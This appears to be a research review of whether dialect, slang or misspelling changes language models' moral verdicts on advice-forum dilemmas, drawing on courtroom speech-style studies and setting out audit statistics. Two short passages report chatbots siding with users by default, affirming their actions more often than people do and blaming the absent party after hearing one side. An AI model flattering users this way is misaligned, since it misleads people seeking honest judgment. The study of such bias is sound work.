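# How a Narrator's Writing Style Affects the Moral Verdicts of Language Models

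## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to answer users' messages by training on huge amounts of text. Many users now describe their own quarrels and ask who was in the wrong. The model has only the user's account to judge from, and people write very differently depending on their age, whom they grew up talking to and how long they went to school. So two people who did the same thing might get different verdicts because they write English differently. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of how people judge one another's speech and how models respond to dialect and bad spelling.

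### One quarrel, four ways of writing it

Take a small quarrel over a car. In standard adult prose it might read:

> My cousin borrows my car a lot. She usually brings it back with no gas, and I have never said anything to her about it. On Friday she asked for it again because she had a job interview, and I told her no. She missed the interview, and now she isn't speaking to me. Was I wrong?

A narrator who writes African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak, might put it this way:

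> My cousin borrow my car a lot. She be bringing it back with no gas, and I ain't never said nothing to her about it. Friday she asked for it again cause she had a job interview, and I told her no. She missed the interview, and now she not speaking to me. Was I wrong?

A teenager typing online:

> ok so my cousin borrows my car like a lot. she usually brings it back w no gas n ive never said anything to her abt it. friday she hit me up for it again bc she had a job interview and i was like nah. she missed the interview and now shes not speaking to me. was i wrong fr

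And a writer whose errors many readers would put down to little schooling:

> My cousin borrows my car alot, she usualy brings it back with no gas and I have never spoke to her about it. On friday she asked for it again becuase she had a job intervew and I told her no. She missed the intervew and now she isnt speaking to me, was I wrong.

All four narrators report the same facts in the same order:

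1. The cousin often borrows the narrator's car.
2. She usually returns it with no gas.
3. The narrator has never raised this with her.
4. On Friday she asked for the car because she had a job interview.
5. The narrator refused.
6. She missed the interview and has stopped speaking to the narrator.

The AAE version needs some checking against this list, because a reader who does not know the dialect can misread it. *She be bringing it back* does not mean "she is bringing it back". APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on African American English, part of a reference work on the world's contact languages, explains that this *be* marks repeated actions, so here it expresses the "usually" in fact 2. The
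 chapter also records the bare verb in *my cousin borrow* and the multiple negatives in *ain't never said nothing*, which together mean a single "never". *She not speaking* leaves out *is*. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online guide with recordings of speakers, notes that AAE drops *is* and *are* but never *am*, so "I coming over", which someone might write to sound Black, is ungrammatical in the dialect.

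The AAE version had to leave out some authentic AAE. *She come asking me for it* would sound right, but APiCS Online translates *come* in that position as "had the audacity to", so using it would have given the narrator a grievance that the standard version lacks. The slang version has a similar but milder problem, because some readers may find *i was like nah* a more offhand refusal than *I told her no*. It is hard to write convincing slang without such overtones, and adding "lol" would have made the problem worse.

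The AAE passage also uses dialect features more often than real speakers do. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) found habitual *be* about 30 times per 10,000 sentences in interviews with native speakers and 44 times per 10,000 in a large set of tweets, so most real narrators would not use it even once in a story this short. Having a model write the passage can introduce new facts, even if the dialect sounds authentic. Black Americans who rated model-written AAE for *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) found it as authentic as transcribed interviews, but when Dunlap and McCoy had three models speak as African Americans in an interview, the models often mentioned gangs, poverty and absent fathers without being asked about them.

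### Narrator, verdict, style, register, dialect

The narrator is the person who writes the account and is usually a party to the conflict. A moral verdict is a model's judgment of who is at fault or how wrong an act was. Writing style is how the account is written, including its vocabulary, grammar, spelling, punctuation and formality, as distinct from the facts it reports.

That last definition is wider than the one linguists use. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) explains that linguists reserve "style" for the language habits of a person, or of a group in a particular period, while computer scientists apply it loosely to almost any attribute of a text, including whether it sounds positive or negative. Yang and Carpuat consider sentiment closer to content, and for moral verdicts they are surely right, because an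 account rewritten to sound angrier gives the reader new information about the narrator.

A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation. People write differently to a landlord than to a friend, and the teenager above would probably not send *i was like nah* to a school principal. A dialect is a variety used by a particular community, and it differs from the standard in grammar, vocabulary and sound. The two overlap in practice, since many people who speak AAE keep it for family and close friends and write Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach, everywhere else.

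The misspelled version is a failed attempt at standard English, so it is neither a register nor a dialect. *She not speaking* follows a rule of AAE, but someone who does not know AAE may see it as the same sort of mistake as *she isnt speeking*. A model could conceivably respond to both in the same way.

### How a feature comes to point to a group

People pick up most of their language from those they talk to, so where neighborhoods and friendships divide by race, class or age, habits of speech diverge along the same lines without anyone intending it. Once enough listeners notice a habit, it carries a social meaning, and speakers can adopt or avoid it to sound like a certain kind of person. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, a pronunciation that had simply marked its speakers as islanders came to mark them as a particular kind of islander. Language models learn from text written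 by people who make these associations, and can absorb them.

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched 59 million tweets to census figures for the small areas they came from. They then used a statistical model of neighborhood and wording to identify one set of users whose language aligned with Black neighborhoods and another whose language aligned with white ones. Habitual *be* was about 12 times as frequent in the first group's tweets as in the second's.

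Twelve times sounds close to proof of who is writing. However, the white-aligned collection was much larger, at 7.3 million tweets against 0.83 million. Pool the two, pick a tweet that contains habitual *be*, and the chance that it comes from the Black-aligned collection is roughly

(12 × 0.83) / (12 × 0.83 + 7.3) ≈ 0.58.

A reader who guessed "Black-aligned" every time the feature appeared would be wrong in about four cases out of ten. Even that figure overstates how well the feature indicates race, because Blodgett and colleagues sorted the users by their wording and did not know any author's race. They also stress that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. The absence of the feature is even weaker evidence, because nearly every tweet lacks it, whoever the writer is.

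Some dialect features identify a narrator's background more reliably than others. According to ORAAL, the missing *is* in *she not speaking* distinguishes AAE from other American dialects, but stacked negatives occur in many of them, so many white narrators could also write *ain't never said nothing*. A feature can also become less informative as more people adopt it. Of 31 spellings that Blodgett and colleagues took from earlier studies of AAE, *brotha* was the only one not associated with the Black-aligned language, apparently because its use had become widespread. Style is probably an even less reliable sign of age and schooling, since adults use teenage slang, and misspellings can come from second-language writers, dyslexic writers and people typing while travelling.

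### The forum that supplies the test cases

Much of the research on models and everyday morality draws on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. A user describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five labels and a reason, and users vote on the replies. The label in the highest-scoring reply becomes the official verdict (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*).

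| Label | Short for | Who is at fault | Does it blame the narrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | The narrator | Yes |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | The other party | No |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | Both | Yes |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | Neither | No |
| INFO | More information needed | No verdict yet | Undecided |

Researchers use these posts because they are real, full of awkward detail and written in the first person, much like what a user would type to a chatbot. The five fixed labels make moral opinions countable. New posts arrive constantly, so researchers can choose ones too recent to be in a model's training data. The format has spread as a result. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models argue over the posts with one another, and in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), unrelated text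 is added to the prompt.

The crowd's verdict can't be treated as the correct answer, though. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave 10,826 posts to seven models and found low agreement between them. In one post, the narrator had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. The top Reddit reply was YTA. Two models also chose YTA, two chose NTA, two chose NAH and one chose ESH. A test of writing style doesn't need a correct answer, because it only measures whether the same facts get the same label when the style changes.

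### Do people really ask chatbots this?

People do ask language models for moral verdicts, although the available counts cover a broader category. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or under 1% of all conversations. The classifier looked for questions like "What do I do about…?", so these are not requests for a verdict as such. Claude still gave verdicts, and in the relationship conversations it commonly agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

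Other signs are more anecdotal. A reporter in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) asked ChatGPT to mediate a spat with a new boyfriend. The piece also cites a survey by the dating company Match Group in which almost half of Generation Z used AI for dating advice. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, describe "who was wrong?" as an increasingly common question for chatbots. They wrote 690 simulated requests of this kind with a model's help and gave them to four models. None explicitly refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit judgment about 65% of the time, while the other three more often discussed the situation without saying who was at fault. A verdict in ordinary use can therefore be vaguer than a forum label, which makes a shift in it harder to see.

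Models also tend to favor the narrator by default. Fortune (2026) reported a study in the journal *Science* in which chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. Any effect of style would be in addition to this tendency, and might appear as models favoring one narrator less than another.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher has a model judge a thousand stories like the one about the car, each in standard prose and again in another style. The simplest question is whether the verdict changes, and the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after the rewrite. The flip rate means little unless it is compared with the noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when the model judges the identical text again. Some flips don't affect whether the narrator is blamed. If the label on the car story goes from NTA to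 NAH, the model stops blaming the cousin, but it blames the narrator in neither case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered forum posts in various ways. Of the resulting flips, 42% left the narrator's position unchanged, and the other 58% switched the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse.

Whether the verdict moves in one direction is a separate matter, because flips can cancel out. van Nuenen and Sachdeva measure this as

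(flips towards blaming the narrator − flips towards clearing the narrator) / (all flips of either kind),

which runs from −1 to +1. If 50 of the thousand stories flip towards blame and 50 towards clearing, the score is 0. If 90 flip towards blame and 10 the other way, it is 0.8, and yet the flip rate is 10% in both cases. Trivial edits, such as a sentence about the weather, behaved like the balanced case in their data. By contrast, having the narrator insist on having done nothing wrong raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points.

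Another question, which makes the subject a matter of fairness, is whether verdicts shift against an identifiable group. A consistent shift towards blame is not enough to show this. If AAE, slang and misspelling all increase blame by the same amount, the model may be responding to any departure from standard prose, with the most blame added for whoever departs from it most. If only AAE increases blame, the dialect itself is the likelier cause. Even then, the shift would affect people who write to chatbots in AAE, some of whom are not Black, and would not affect Black narrators who write standard English. Whether the shift would be unfair is a further question, since style might sometimes be legitimate evidence about a narrator. The experiments of van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide evidence on whether verdicts change and in which direction, but not on whether they shift against a group. The researchers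 tested no style that readers associate with a dialect, an age or a level of schooling, and they deliberately collected no information about who had written the posts.

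## How people judge speakers and writers by their style

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so people's reactions to style are a reasonable place to start. In 1960 W. Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual speakers in Montreal giving the same information once in English and once in French. Listeners rated the speakers lower on most qualities in the French recordings. Psychologists call this design a matched-guise test, and researchers have since adapted it to language models.

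Many later experiments on style and credibility use real or simulated trials. A juror, like someone reading about a quarrel on a forum, must work out what happened from people's accounts of it. However, most of the witnesses are bystanders rather than parties to the dispute, and listeners usually rate whether to believe them, not whether they behaved badly.

### The Duke courtroom studies

In the summer of 1974, researchers from Duke University taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, collecting more than 150 hours of speech. Conley, O'Barr and Lind, in *The Power of Language* (1978), describe a recurring style with many hedges ("kinda", "I think"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), intensifiers ("very", "definitely") and polite forms ("sir"). Its speakers also often made statements with the rising tone of a question. Poor and uneducated witnesses used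 this style most, and women used it more than men, so the researchers named it powerless speech. Expert witnesses and well-educated men in white-collar jobs used few of these features, and the researchers called their style powerful speech. The names refer to who tended to speak in each way, not to whether the style itself put a witness at a disadvantage.

The researchers used the testimony of a real witness who had spoken in the powerless style. She had been in an ambulance with a friend when it collided with a car, and the friend died soon afterwards. Actors recorded her testimony roughly as she had given it, then again with most of the powerless features removed. When asked how long the ambulance took to arrive, the witness answers, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" in the powerless version and "Twenty minutes" in the powerful one. A woman played the witness on one pair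 of tapes and a man on the other. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges, 73 hesitations and 35 intensifiers, compared with 2 hedges, 13 hesitations and no intensifiers on her powerful tape.

Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes, as evidence in a lawsuit by the dead patient's family, and rated the witness from −5 to +5. Conley and colleagues report these averages:

| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
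|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Both witnesses did worse on every rating when they used the powerless style. Every difference was statistically significant except the one in how convincing the woman was, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. Still, the students rated both powerless witnesses positively for truthfulness, so they seem to have believed them less firmly rather than taken them for liars. Erickson and colleagues reported a similar result from the same project in 1978. *She was quite capable of asserting herself* (Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich, 2017) reports that Erickson and colleagues found a larger effect when witness and listener were the same sex, and that they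 suggested hedges and hesitations make a witness sound unsure of the facts.

That explanation makes it hard to treat this as a pure effect of style. A witness who says "it seems like it was about twenty minutes" has committed herself to less than one who says "twenty minutes", and a sensible listener might rely on her less. "Uh" and "sir" are more likely to be purely matters of style, but the tapes varied all these features together. Conley and colleagues accept that style may sometimes be a real clue to whether a witness is telling the truth. They worry that low-status witnesses will be taken less seriously because of how they habitually talk, which is close to what philosophers call testimonial injustice.

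*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), a later mock-trial study, varied two of the features separately. The speaker was the defendant, which makes the study closer to the case of a narrator judged for their own conduct. Listeners rated him as most authoritative and attractive when he used few hedges and few hesitations, and both features also affected how guilty he seemed. Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich mention one exception, in which hedges and hesitations together had a relatively positive effect on how authoritative he sounded.

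### Trying too hard, and being told about style

A witness who avoids powerless speech by speaking as formally as possible may fare no better. On the Durham tapes, an assistant ambulance attendant with little training said "seventy-two hours" for three days and called a woman "comatose" when she had been unconscious. The researchers called this hypercorrect speech. When students heard testimony in this style, they rated the witness 2.05 for being convincing, compared with 3.19 for the same testimony in ordinary formal English. His competence rating fell from 2.19 to −0.09.

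The misspelled version of the car story is the closest of the four to this, since its writer also tries to write standard English and fails. The comparison is limited, because an attendant's misuse of "comatose" gives the jury some evidence about his medical knowledge, which matters if he is testifying about a patient's health, while misspelling "interview" gives no evidence about whether it was wrong to refuse a cousin the car.

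The Duke group also compared witnesses who gave long answers with those who gave short answers to many questions. Longer answers helped the witness in some combinations of the witness's sex and the listeners' legal training, but made no clear difference in others. Listeners seemed to take short answers as a sign that the lawyer had little faith in the witness, and may have judged the witness partly on that basis.

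Conley and colleagues then repeated the main experiment but varied the judge's instructions. A third of the listeners heard the standard instructions. The judge also told another third that ways of speaking often reflect a person's background. For the rest, the judge described several features of powerless speech and warned that a witness who used them might just be a cautious speaker. Neither addition significantly reduced the effect. Among listeners who heard the most detailed warning, the man's powerless testimony scored 0.19 for being convincing and his powerful testimony scored 2.76.

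The researchers concluded that instructions were unlikely to solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic, because even the most detailed version left jurors to decide whether a witness's manner indicated evasion, and nobody told them to ignore it. The experiment therefore shows that making people aware of style did not help, but it does not show that they cannot set style aside.

### The same hesitation from a child, an adult and an expert

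Most of these listeners were undergraduates and heard the testimony aloud. In *The Impact of Age, Speech Style, and Question Form*, Ruva and Bryant (2004) instead gave 276 potential jurors written transcripts of a murder trial. The witness was 6, 10 or 22 years old and spoke in either a powerful or a powerless style. Powerless speech reduced the adult's credibility significantly more than the child's, perhaps because readers expect children to hesitate and don't hold it against them.

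Ruva and Bryant also found that the jurors' verdicts and sentences were correlated with how credible they considered the witness. This is some evidence that credibility affects the outcome, but jurors who had already decided that the defendant was guilty may have found a prosecution witness more believable for that reason.

Expertise, like age, seems to affect how audiences judge a speaker's style. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* describes an experiment in which many hesitations made a highly expert speaker less persuasive but made no difference for the other speakers. Together with the results for children, this suggests that a style hurts speakers most when it falls short of what the audience expected of them. A reader who knew that the third version of the car story came from a fifteen-year-old might not mind *like a lot*, but might be less patient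 with a forty-year-old narrator. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested slang.

The results also depend on whether researchers measure opinions of the speaker or acceptance of what the speaker says. Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, note that earlier studies fairly consistently found better ratings for powerful speakers, but the four that measured persuasion had mixed results. One found no effect on attitudes. Another found that powerful speech changed more minds on audiotape than in writing, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the Duke results to typed messages.

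Hosman and colleagues had 115 students read a speech in favor of raising a university's parking fees by $100 a year. The arguments were strong or weak, and the speech contained either about fifteen hedges, hesitations and tag questions or none. The researchers expected style to matter more for some combinations of reader and argument than for others, but they did not find this. In a further analysis, they found that style had a small direct effect on readers' attitudes to the fee, and indirect effects through the thoughts the speech prompted.

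Even this small effect may not be due to style alone. In the powerful version, a professor reports that higher fees are linked to better facilities "in virtually every case" and says they *would* pay for repairs. In the powerless version, the link holds "in some cases" and higher fees *might* pay for repairs, so the professor is also reporting weaker evidence. A researcher who adds hedges to moral dilemmas by hand could easily change the content in the same way.

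### A complainant who sounded too sure

Firm speech helped speakers in the Duke studies, but it may have done harm in a trial that Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich examined. In *R v. Wagar*, heard in Alberta in 2014, a woman accused Alexander Wagar of raping her in a bathroom at a house party. Both were homeless at the time of the party, used drugs and had criminal records, so neither had the social standing that went with powerful speech in Durham.

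The two nonetheless testified in very different styles. Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich counted hedges, tag questions (such as a "right?" at the end of a statement) and self-corrections in the passages where each described the same disputed events. Wagar used at least one of these in 19 of his 38 utterances, but the complainant did so in only 5 of her 58. The Duke findings imply she should have seemed the more credible of the two, but the judge, Robin Camp, found her not credible and acquitted Wagar.

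Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich argue that the complainant's firmness clashed with the judge's idea of how a victim behaves. During cross-examination, Judge Camp told her that she did not have to shout, and later remarked that she was becoming heated. He gave Wagar, the accused, patient advice on how to answer questions. In his reasons, Camp wrote that the complainant was "quite capable of asserting herself with other men", and he took this as a sign that she had not been afraid.

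This is suggestive, but it is hard to separate the effect of her style from the other problems with the trial. The transcript does not record volume, so she may have raised her voice. The remark about other men concerns her behaviour outside the courtroom, so it is more about the content of the evidence than how she gave it. Camp had also asked her why she couldn't just keep her knees together, and a judge who thought like that might well have ruled against her however she spoke. An appeal court overturned the acquittal because it doubted his grasp of the law on consent, and he resigned in 2017 after a disciplinary hearing, although a second trial also ended in acquittal. Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich themselves say that style was only part of the explanation.

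The case is still a reason to be careful with averages. If firm speech makes some speakers more credible and others less credible, an experiment that pools them could find little effect because the two effects offset each other.

### Rachel Jeantel's testimony

Rachel Jeantel's dialect became an obstacle when she testified in the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, who had shot the Black teenager Trayvon Martin in Florida. Jeantel, a 19-year-old friend of Martin's, had been on the phone with him until moments before his death. She was the leading prosecution witness and testified for nearly six hours in African American English (AAE). Rickford and King, in *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (2016), cite one juror's recollection that nobody mentioned her in more than 16 hours of deliberation. Another juror, known as B37, told CNN that she had often found Jeantel hard to understand and had not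 found her credible.

Rickford and King consider several reasons why Jeantel might not have been understood. She blamed an underbite, but they thought it affected her speech only slightly. The courtroom had poor acoustics, so they had a phonetician, Mark Liberman, compare the volume of her voice with the prosecutor's. Two of her phrases averaged 73.0 and 70.5 decibels, and two of his averaged 74.5 and 69.7. She was about as loud as he was, though Liberman thought her low pitch could have made her harder to follow.

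Her grammar probably caused more trouble. Speakers of AAE can say *she BIN married*, with stress on the verb, to mean that a woman has long been married and still is. Many other Americans would assume that the marriage is over. When Rickford tested this construction in 1975, 23 of 25 Black respondents but only 8 of 25 white respondents answered the first question about it correctly. Jeantel used it several times in her deposition and testimony. Her listeners also had few chances to correct their mistakes. When a juror tried to check whether a man was following Martin "again" or "still", the judge told her that jurors could not ask questions. The jury had no transcript and apparently never asked to hear passages again, though it could have.

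Yet the jurors also discounted some testimony they had understood. Jeantel testified that Martin had called Zimmerman a "creepy-ass cracker", which the defense presented as a racial insult. B37 thought that Martin probably had said it. She apparently accepted this part of the testimony, which could be used against Martin, while finding Jeantel as a whole not credible. Rickford and King call her hearing selective and point to her phrase "type of life that they live". Comprehension and attitude can also mix, as they do with "creepy-ass cracker". In AAE the ending *-ass* is often close to neutral among friends, but an outsider could understand each word and still take the whole phrase as much more hostile than the speaker intended.

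None of this shows that Jeantel's dialect decided the verdict. No second jury heard the same testimony in standard English, and B37 was one of six jurors, giving her reasons after the verdict. In *Language on Trial*, King and Rickford (2023) say it is difficult to single out any one factor behind the acquittal, and they list factors other than dialect, including the choice of charge and the makeup of the jury.

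### What the court reporters wrote down

Misunderstanding is easier to measure than prejudice because there is a correct answer to compare with. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues watched Jeantel defend herself against things she had not said, which prompted them to test court reporters, who produce the official record. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), they played sentences of everyday AAE, recorded by nine native speakers, to 27 court reporters, about a third of those working in Philadelphia's courts.

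The court reporters Jones and Kalbfeld describe worked in conditions that were in some ways easier than a courtroom. The audio was loud and clear, each sentence played twice, and they had ten seconds to write it down. Their certification requires 95% accuracy, mostly on the speech of lawyers and judges. On these recordings they got 82.9% of the words right, and only 59.5% of the sentences were fully correct. In 31% of cases the errors changed who did something, what they did, when or where. *He a delivery man* was written as "he's Larry, man". One reporter heard *he don't be in that neighborhood* and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes a statement that a man stays away into a statement that a group is going there.

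Some of these errors might not have occurred in a real trial, where the surrounding testimony would have made clear that nobody named Larry was involved. The reporters' paraphrases are more worrying for written accounts. When asked to put each sentence into classroom English, they got only 33% right, and they sometimes failed even after transcribing every word correctly. In those cases they had trouble with the grammar rather than the sound, so reading a perfect transcript would not have helped.

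The car story shows how such an error could change a moral verdict without any ill will. A reader who takes *she be bringing it back with no gas* to describe a single occasion will think the narrator made the cousin miss a job interview over one empty tank. That reader may well blame the narrator, and the verdict would be fair if the tank had been empty only once.

Readers are prejudiced if they understand a story correctly but judge it differently because of who seems to be telling it. A simple test is to have readers restate the facts before they give a verdict. If they get the facts right and still blame the AAE narrator more often, misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. The court reporters never judged anyone's credibility, so the study did not measure how often this happens. It does show that the same people can both misunderstand speakers and be prejudiced against them. In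 conversations afterwards, many reporters assumed that the speakers were criminals, and many wished they spoke "better" English. Black reporters often made a point of saying that they did not talk that way themselves. They did not do significantly better than white reporters, although with only 27 participants the study could have missed a modest difference.

A wrong paraphrase does not rule out prejudice either. King and Rickford describe work by the linguist Donald Rubin in which people heard the same recorded voice while looking at a picture of either a white or an Asian face. How well they understood the voice could depend on which face they saw. Some listeners apparently stop following a speaker they expect to be hard to follow, so their failure to understand may begin with an assumption about the speaker.

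### Accents and findings of guilt

King and Rickford summarize a study by Dixon, Mahoney and Cocks in which listeners were more inclined to think a suspect guilty when he spoke with a stigmatized regional accent. In a 2019 study by Kurinec and Weaver, mock jurors rated defendants and defense witnesses who spoke African American English (AAE) as less credible and less educated than speakers of mainstream American English, and returned more guilty verdicts. Frumkin and Stone found that the prestige of an eyewitness's accent, together with race and age, affected ratings of accuracy and trustworthiness.

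The study by Kurinec and Weaver is the closest to the concern about chatbots, because the dialect is AAE and the outcome is a judgment of guilt. But jurors who doubt a defendant's word may convict because they don't believe the alibi, without thinking any worse of the act. On a forum or in a chat, the narrator usually admits the act, as in the car story, and asks whether it was wrong. Lower credibility matters less there, though it could still lead a reader to doubt that the cousin really returns the car empty.

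Accents can also lower belief when little is at stake. King and Rickford mention research in which listeners were less likely to believe trivia statements when a non-native speaker read them out. One possible reason is dislike of foreigners. Another is that an unfamiliar accent takes more work to process, and a statement that is hard to process may feel less true. Typing removes the accent and so much of what these listeners were reacting to, but unfamiliar grammar and spelling remain and could take some extra effort to read.

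### Blamed narrators on Reddit

On the forum r/AmItheAsshole, ordinary readers pass moral verdicts on written accounts by one of the parties, a kind of evidence the courtroom studies lack. *Author as Character and Narrator* (Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the forum to study whether the people who get blamed also write differently. It distinguishes the author as a character (the person in the story and what happens to them) from the author as a narrator (the way the story is told). The data were 38,060 posts of at least 500 words. About 23.5% had the verdict YTA (narrator at fault), and the rest had NTA (narrator not at fault).

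For the character, they measured such things as age, gender and how much control the author had over events. For the narrator, they counted pronouns, emotional words, and concrete or tentative language. They then compared the two groups of posts on each feature, using

d = (average in YTA posts − average in NTA posts) / typical spread of the feature across posts.

Blamed narrators used more tentative words, such as "if", "some" and "anything" (d = 0.18), and more words about thinking and feeling (d = 0.22). Narrators the crowd cleared used "I" and "my" more often and wrote in more concrete language. As characters, blamed narrators were more often older and male, and had less control over events. Some features, including the typical order of events and words that convey dominance, made no detectable difference.

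These differences are small. If the use of tentative words follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution in both groups, a d of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen YTA post would contain more of them than a randomly chosen NTA post about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Even alongside the Duke results, the data on tentative words don't show that hedging makes readers less sympathetic, because every post tells a different story. Someone who has behaved badly may be less sure of their position and write more tentatively for that reason. Tentative words would then correlate with blame even if readers judged only the conduct.

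Other correlations in the study are not effects of style. The word most strongly associated with blame was "edit" (0.24), which authors add when they return to change a post. Giorgi and colleagues observe that people often do this after criticism, so the blame probably came before the edit. Authors who mentioned "mom" and "dad" were more often cleared, and those who mentioned girlfriends were more often blamed, presumably because the two kinds of quarrel differ. Counting words does not separate these differences in subject from differences in tone.

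Even the intended division between character and narrator is hard to maintain. Giorgi and colleagues treat gender as a fact about the character, but acknowledge that it may also affect how someone writes. Comparing only posts by people of the same age and gender would remove one source of confusion but leave the larger one, because those people still did different things. As a next step, Giorgi and colleagues suggest changing the verbs in a post to reverse who has power over whom, and having new readers judge it. That would be a real experiment, but the reversal would also change what happened. To isolate style, the rewritten post would have to keep the same people doing the same things to one another.

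## How a rewriting audit is built and what can spoil it

A rewriting audit tests whether a narrator's style changes a model's moral verdict. The auditor takes accounts that people have already written, retells each one in another style and compares the model's verdicts on the two versions. The retelling can spoil the audit, because any accidental difference between the versions can also change the verdict.

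### From an account to a pair of verdicts

The auditor first needs accounts on which verdicts could plausibly differ, because style is unlikely to change the verdict if nearly everyone would clear the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took all 2,939 usable posts from three months of r/AmItheAsshole. This sample has a realistic mix of quarrels but includes many that are easy to judge.

Before anyone rewrites an account, the auditor lists its morally relevant facts, like the six facts of the car story. An auditor who writes the list afterwards may be tempted to dismiss whatever the rewrite lost as unimportant. The list should also rule out additions, such as the extra grievance in *she come asking me for it*.

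A person or a model then retells the account in each style, and a checker compares every version with the list. Versions that fail are corrected or dropped. If one version is dropped, its counterpart in the other style should be dropped too, or the AAE and standard results will come from different sets of quarrels.

The auditor gives each version to the model several times, in a new conversation each time so that the two versions never appear together. The instructions have to be the same and in the same place, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that just moving them to another part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts. The auditor then compares the verdicts pair by pair.

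### The average difference in blame

A model's answers vary from one reading to the next, so each version of an account has a probability of blame rather than a fixed verdict. The audit estimates the average difference in that probability between two styles of the same account:

average over accounts of [P(blame, AAE version) − P(blame, standard version)],

where "blame" means a verdict of YTA or ESH. Suppose a model reads the car story ten times in each style and blames the narrator once in the standard version and four times in the AAE version. The majority verdict clears the narrator both times, so an auditor who compared only majority verdicts would record no change. Yet the estimated probability of blame has risen from 0.1 to 0.4.

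Statisticians call this quantity an average treatment effect, with style as the treatment. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, and notes that the average can depend on which texts the researcher starts from. An auditor who turns standard-English posts into AAE learns how dialect would affect those posts, but the fairness concern is mainly about posts that AAE speakers write themselves. The two averages will differ if AAE speakers tend to describe different quarrels and dialect affects verdicts more in some quarrels than in others.

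### Why the flip rate can miss a bias

Take an invented audit of 1,000 accounts, with one verdict on each version:

| | AAE version blamed | AAE version cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard version blamed** | 270 | 30 |
| **Standard version cleared** | 60 | 640 |

Sixty accounts flip towards blame and 30 towards exoneration, so the flip rate is 9%. If the noise floor is 8.3%, the overall figure van Nuenen and Sachdeva report for their four models, rerunning identical text would produce about 83 flips. The audit has only seven more, which could easily be chance. An auditor who compared only these totals would probably report that dialect made no difference.

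But the model blames 300 narrators in standard English and 330 in AAE, a net shift of 3 percentage points. If style had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a 60–30 split would be surprising. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how surprising:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10.

A value this large would occur by chance less than twice in a thousand audits. The 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the audit gives good evidence of a bias but only a rough idea of its size. The directional score is 30/90, or 0.33. It measures how lopsided the flips are, not how common they are. Six flips one way and three the other would also score 0.33, but McNemar's statistic would be only 1.

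The flip rate can barely move because style does not simply add new flips to the random ones. If a model blames the narrator with probability p in standard prose and p + d in the other style, the chance that one reading of each gives different results is

2p(1 − p) + d(1 − 2p).

The first term is the noise from reading the same text twice, and the second is the change due to style. When p is one half, the second term is zero. A model that blames a narrator 50% of the time in standard prose and 80% of the time in AAE will flip on half of all pairs, as often as if it had read the standard version twice. When p is above one half, a style that makes blame more likely makes flips less frequent.

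The noise floor can also be set too high. In 8.3% of cases, three readings of the same text did not all agree, with a range from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. When only two of the three readings agree, two of the three possible pairs differ, so the chance that any two readings differ is about two thirds of 8.3%, or 5.5%. The 8.3% also includes changes of label that leave the narrator's position the same. Against a floor of 5.5%, the 9% in the example would look like a clear effect. The net shift does not depend on which floor is used.

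Testing many styles on many models also raises the risk of a false alarm. Three styles and four models make 12 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% if the tests are independent. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to the same questions in standard English and African American English, using McNemar's test with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

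### Rewrites that change the facts

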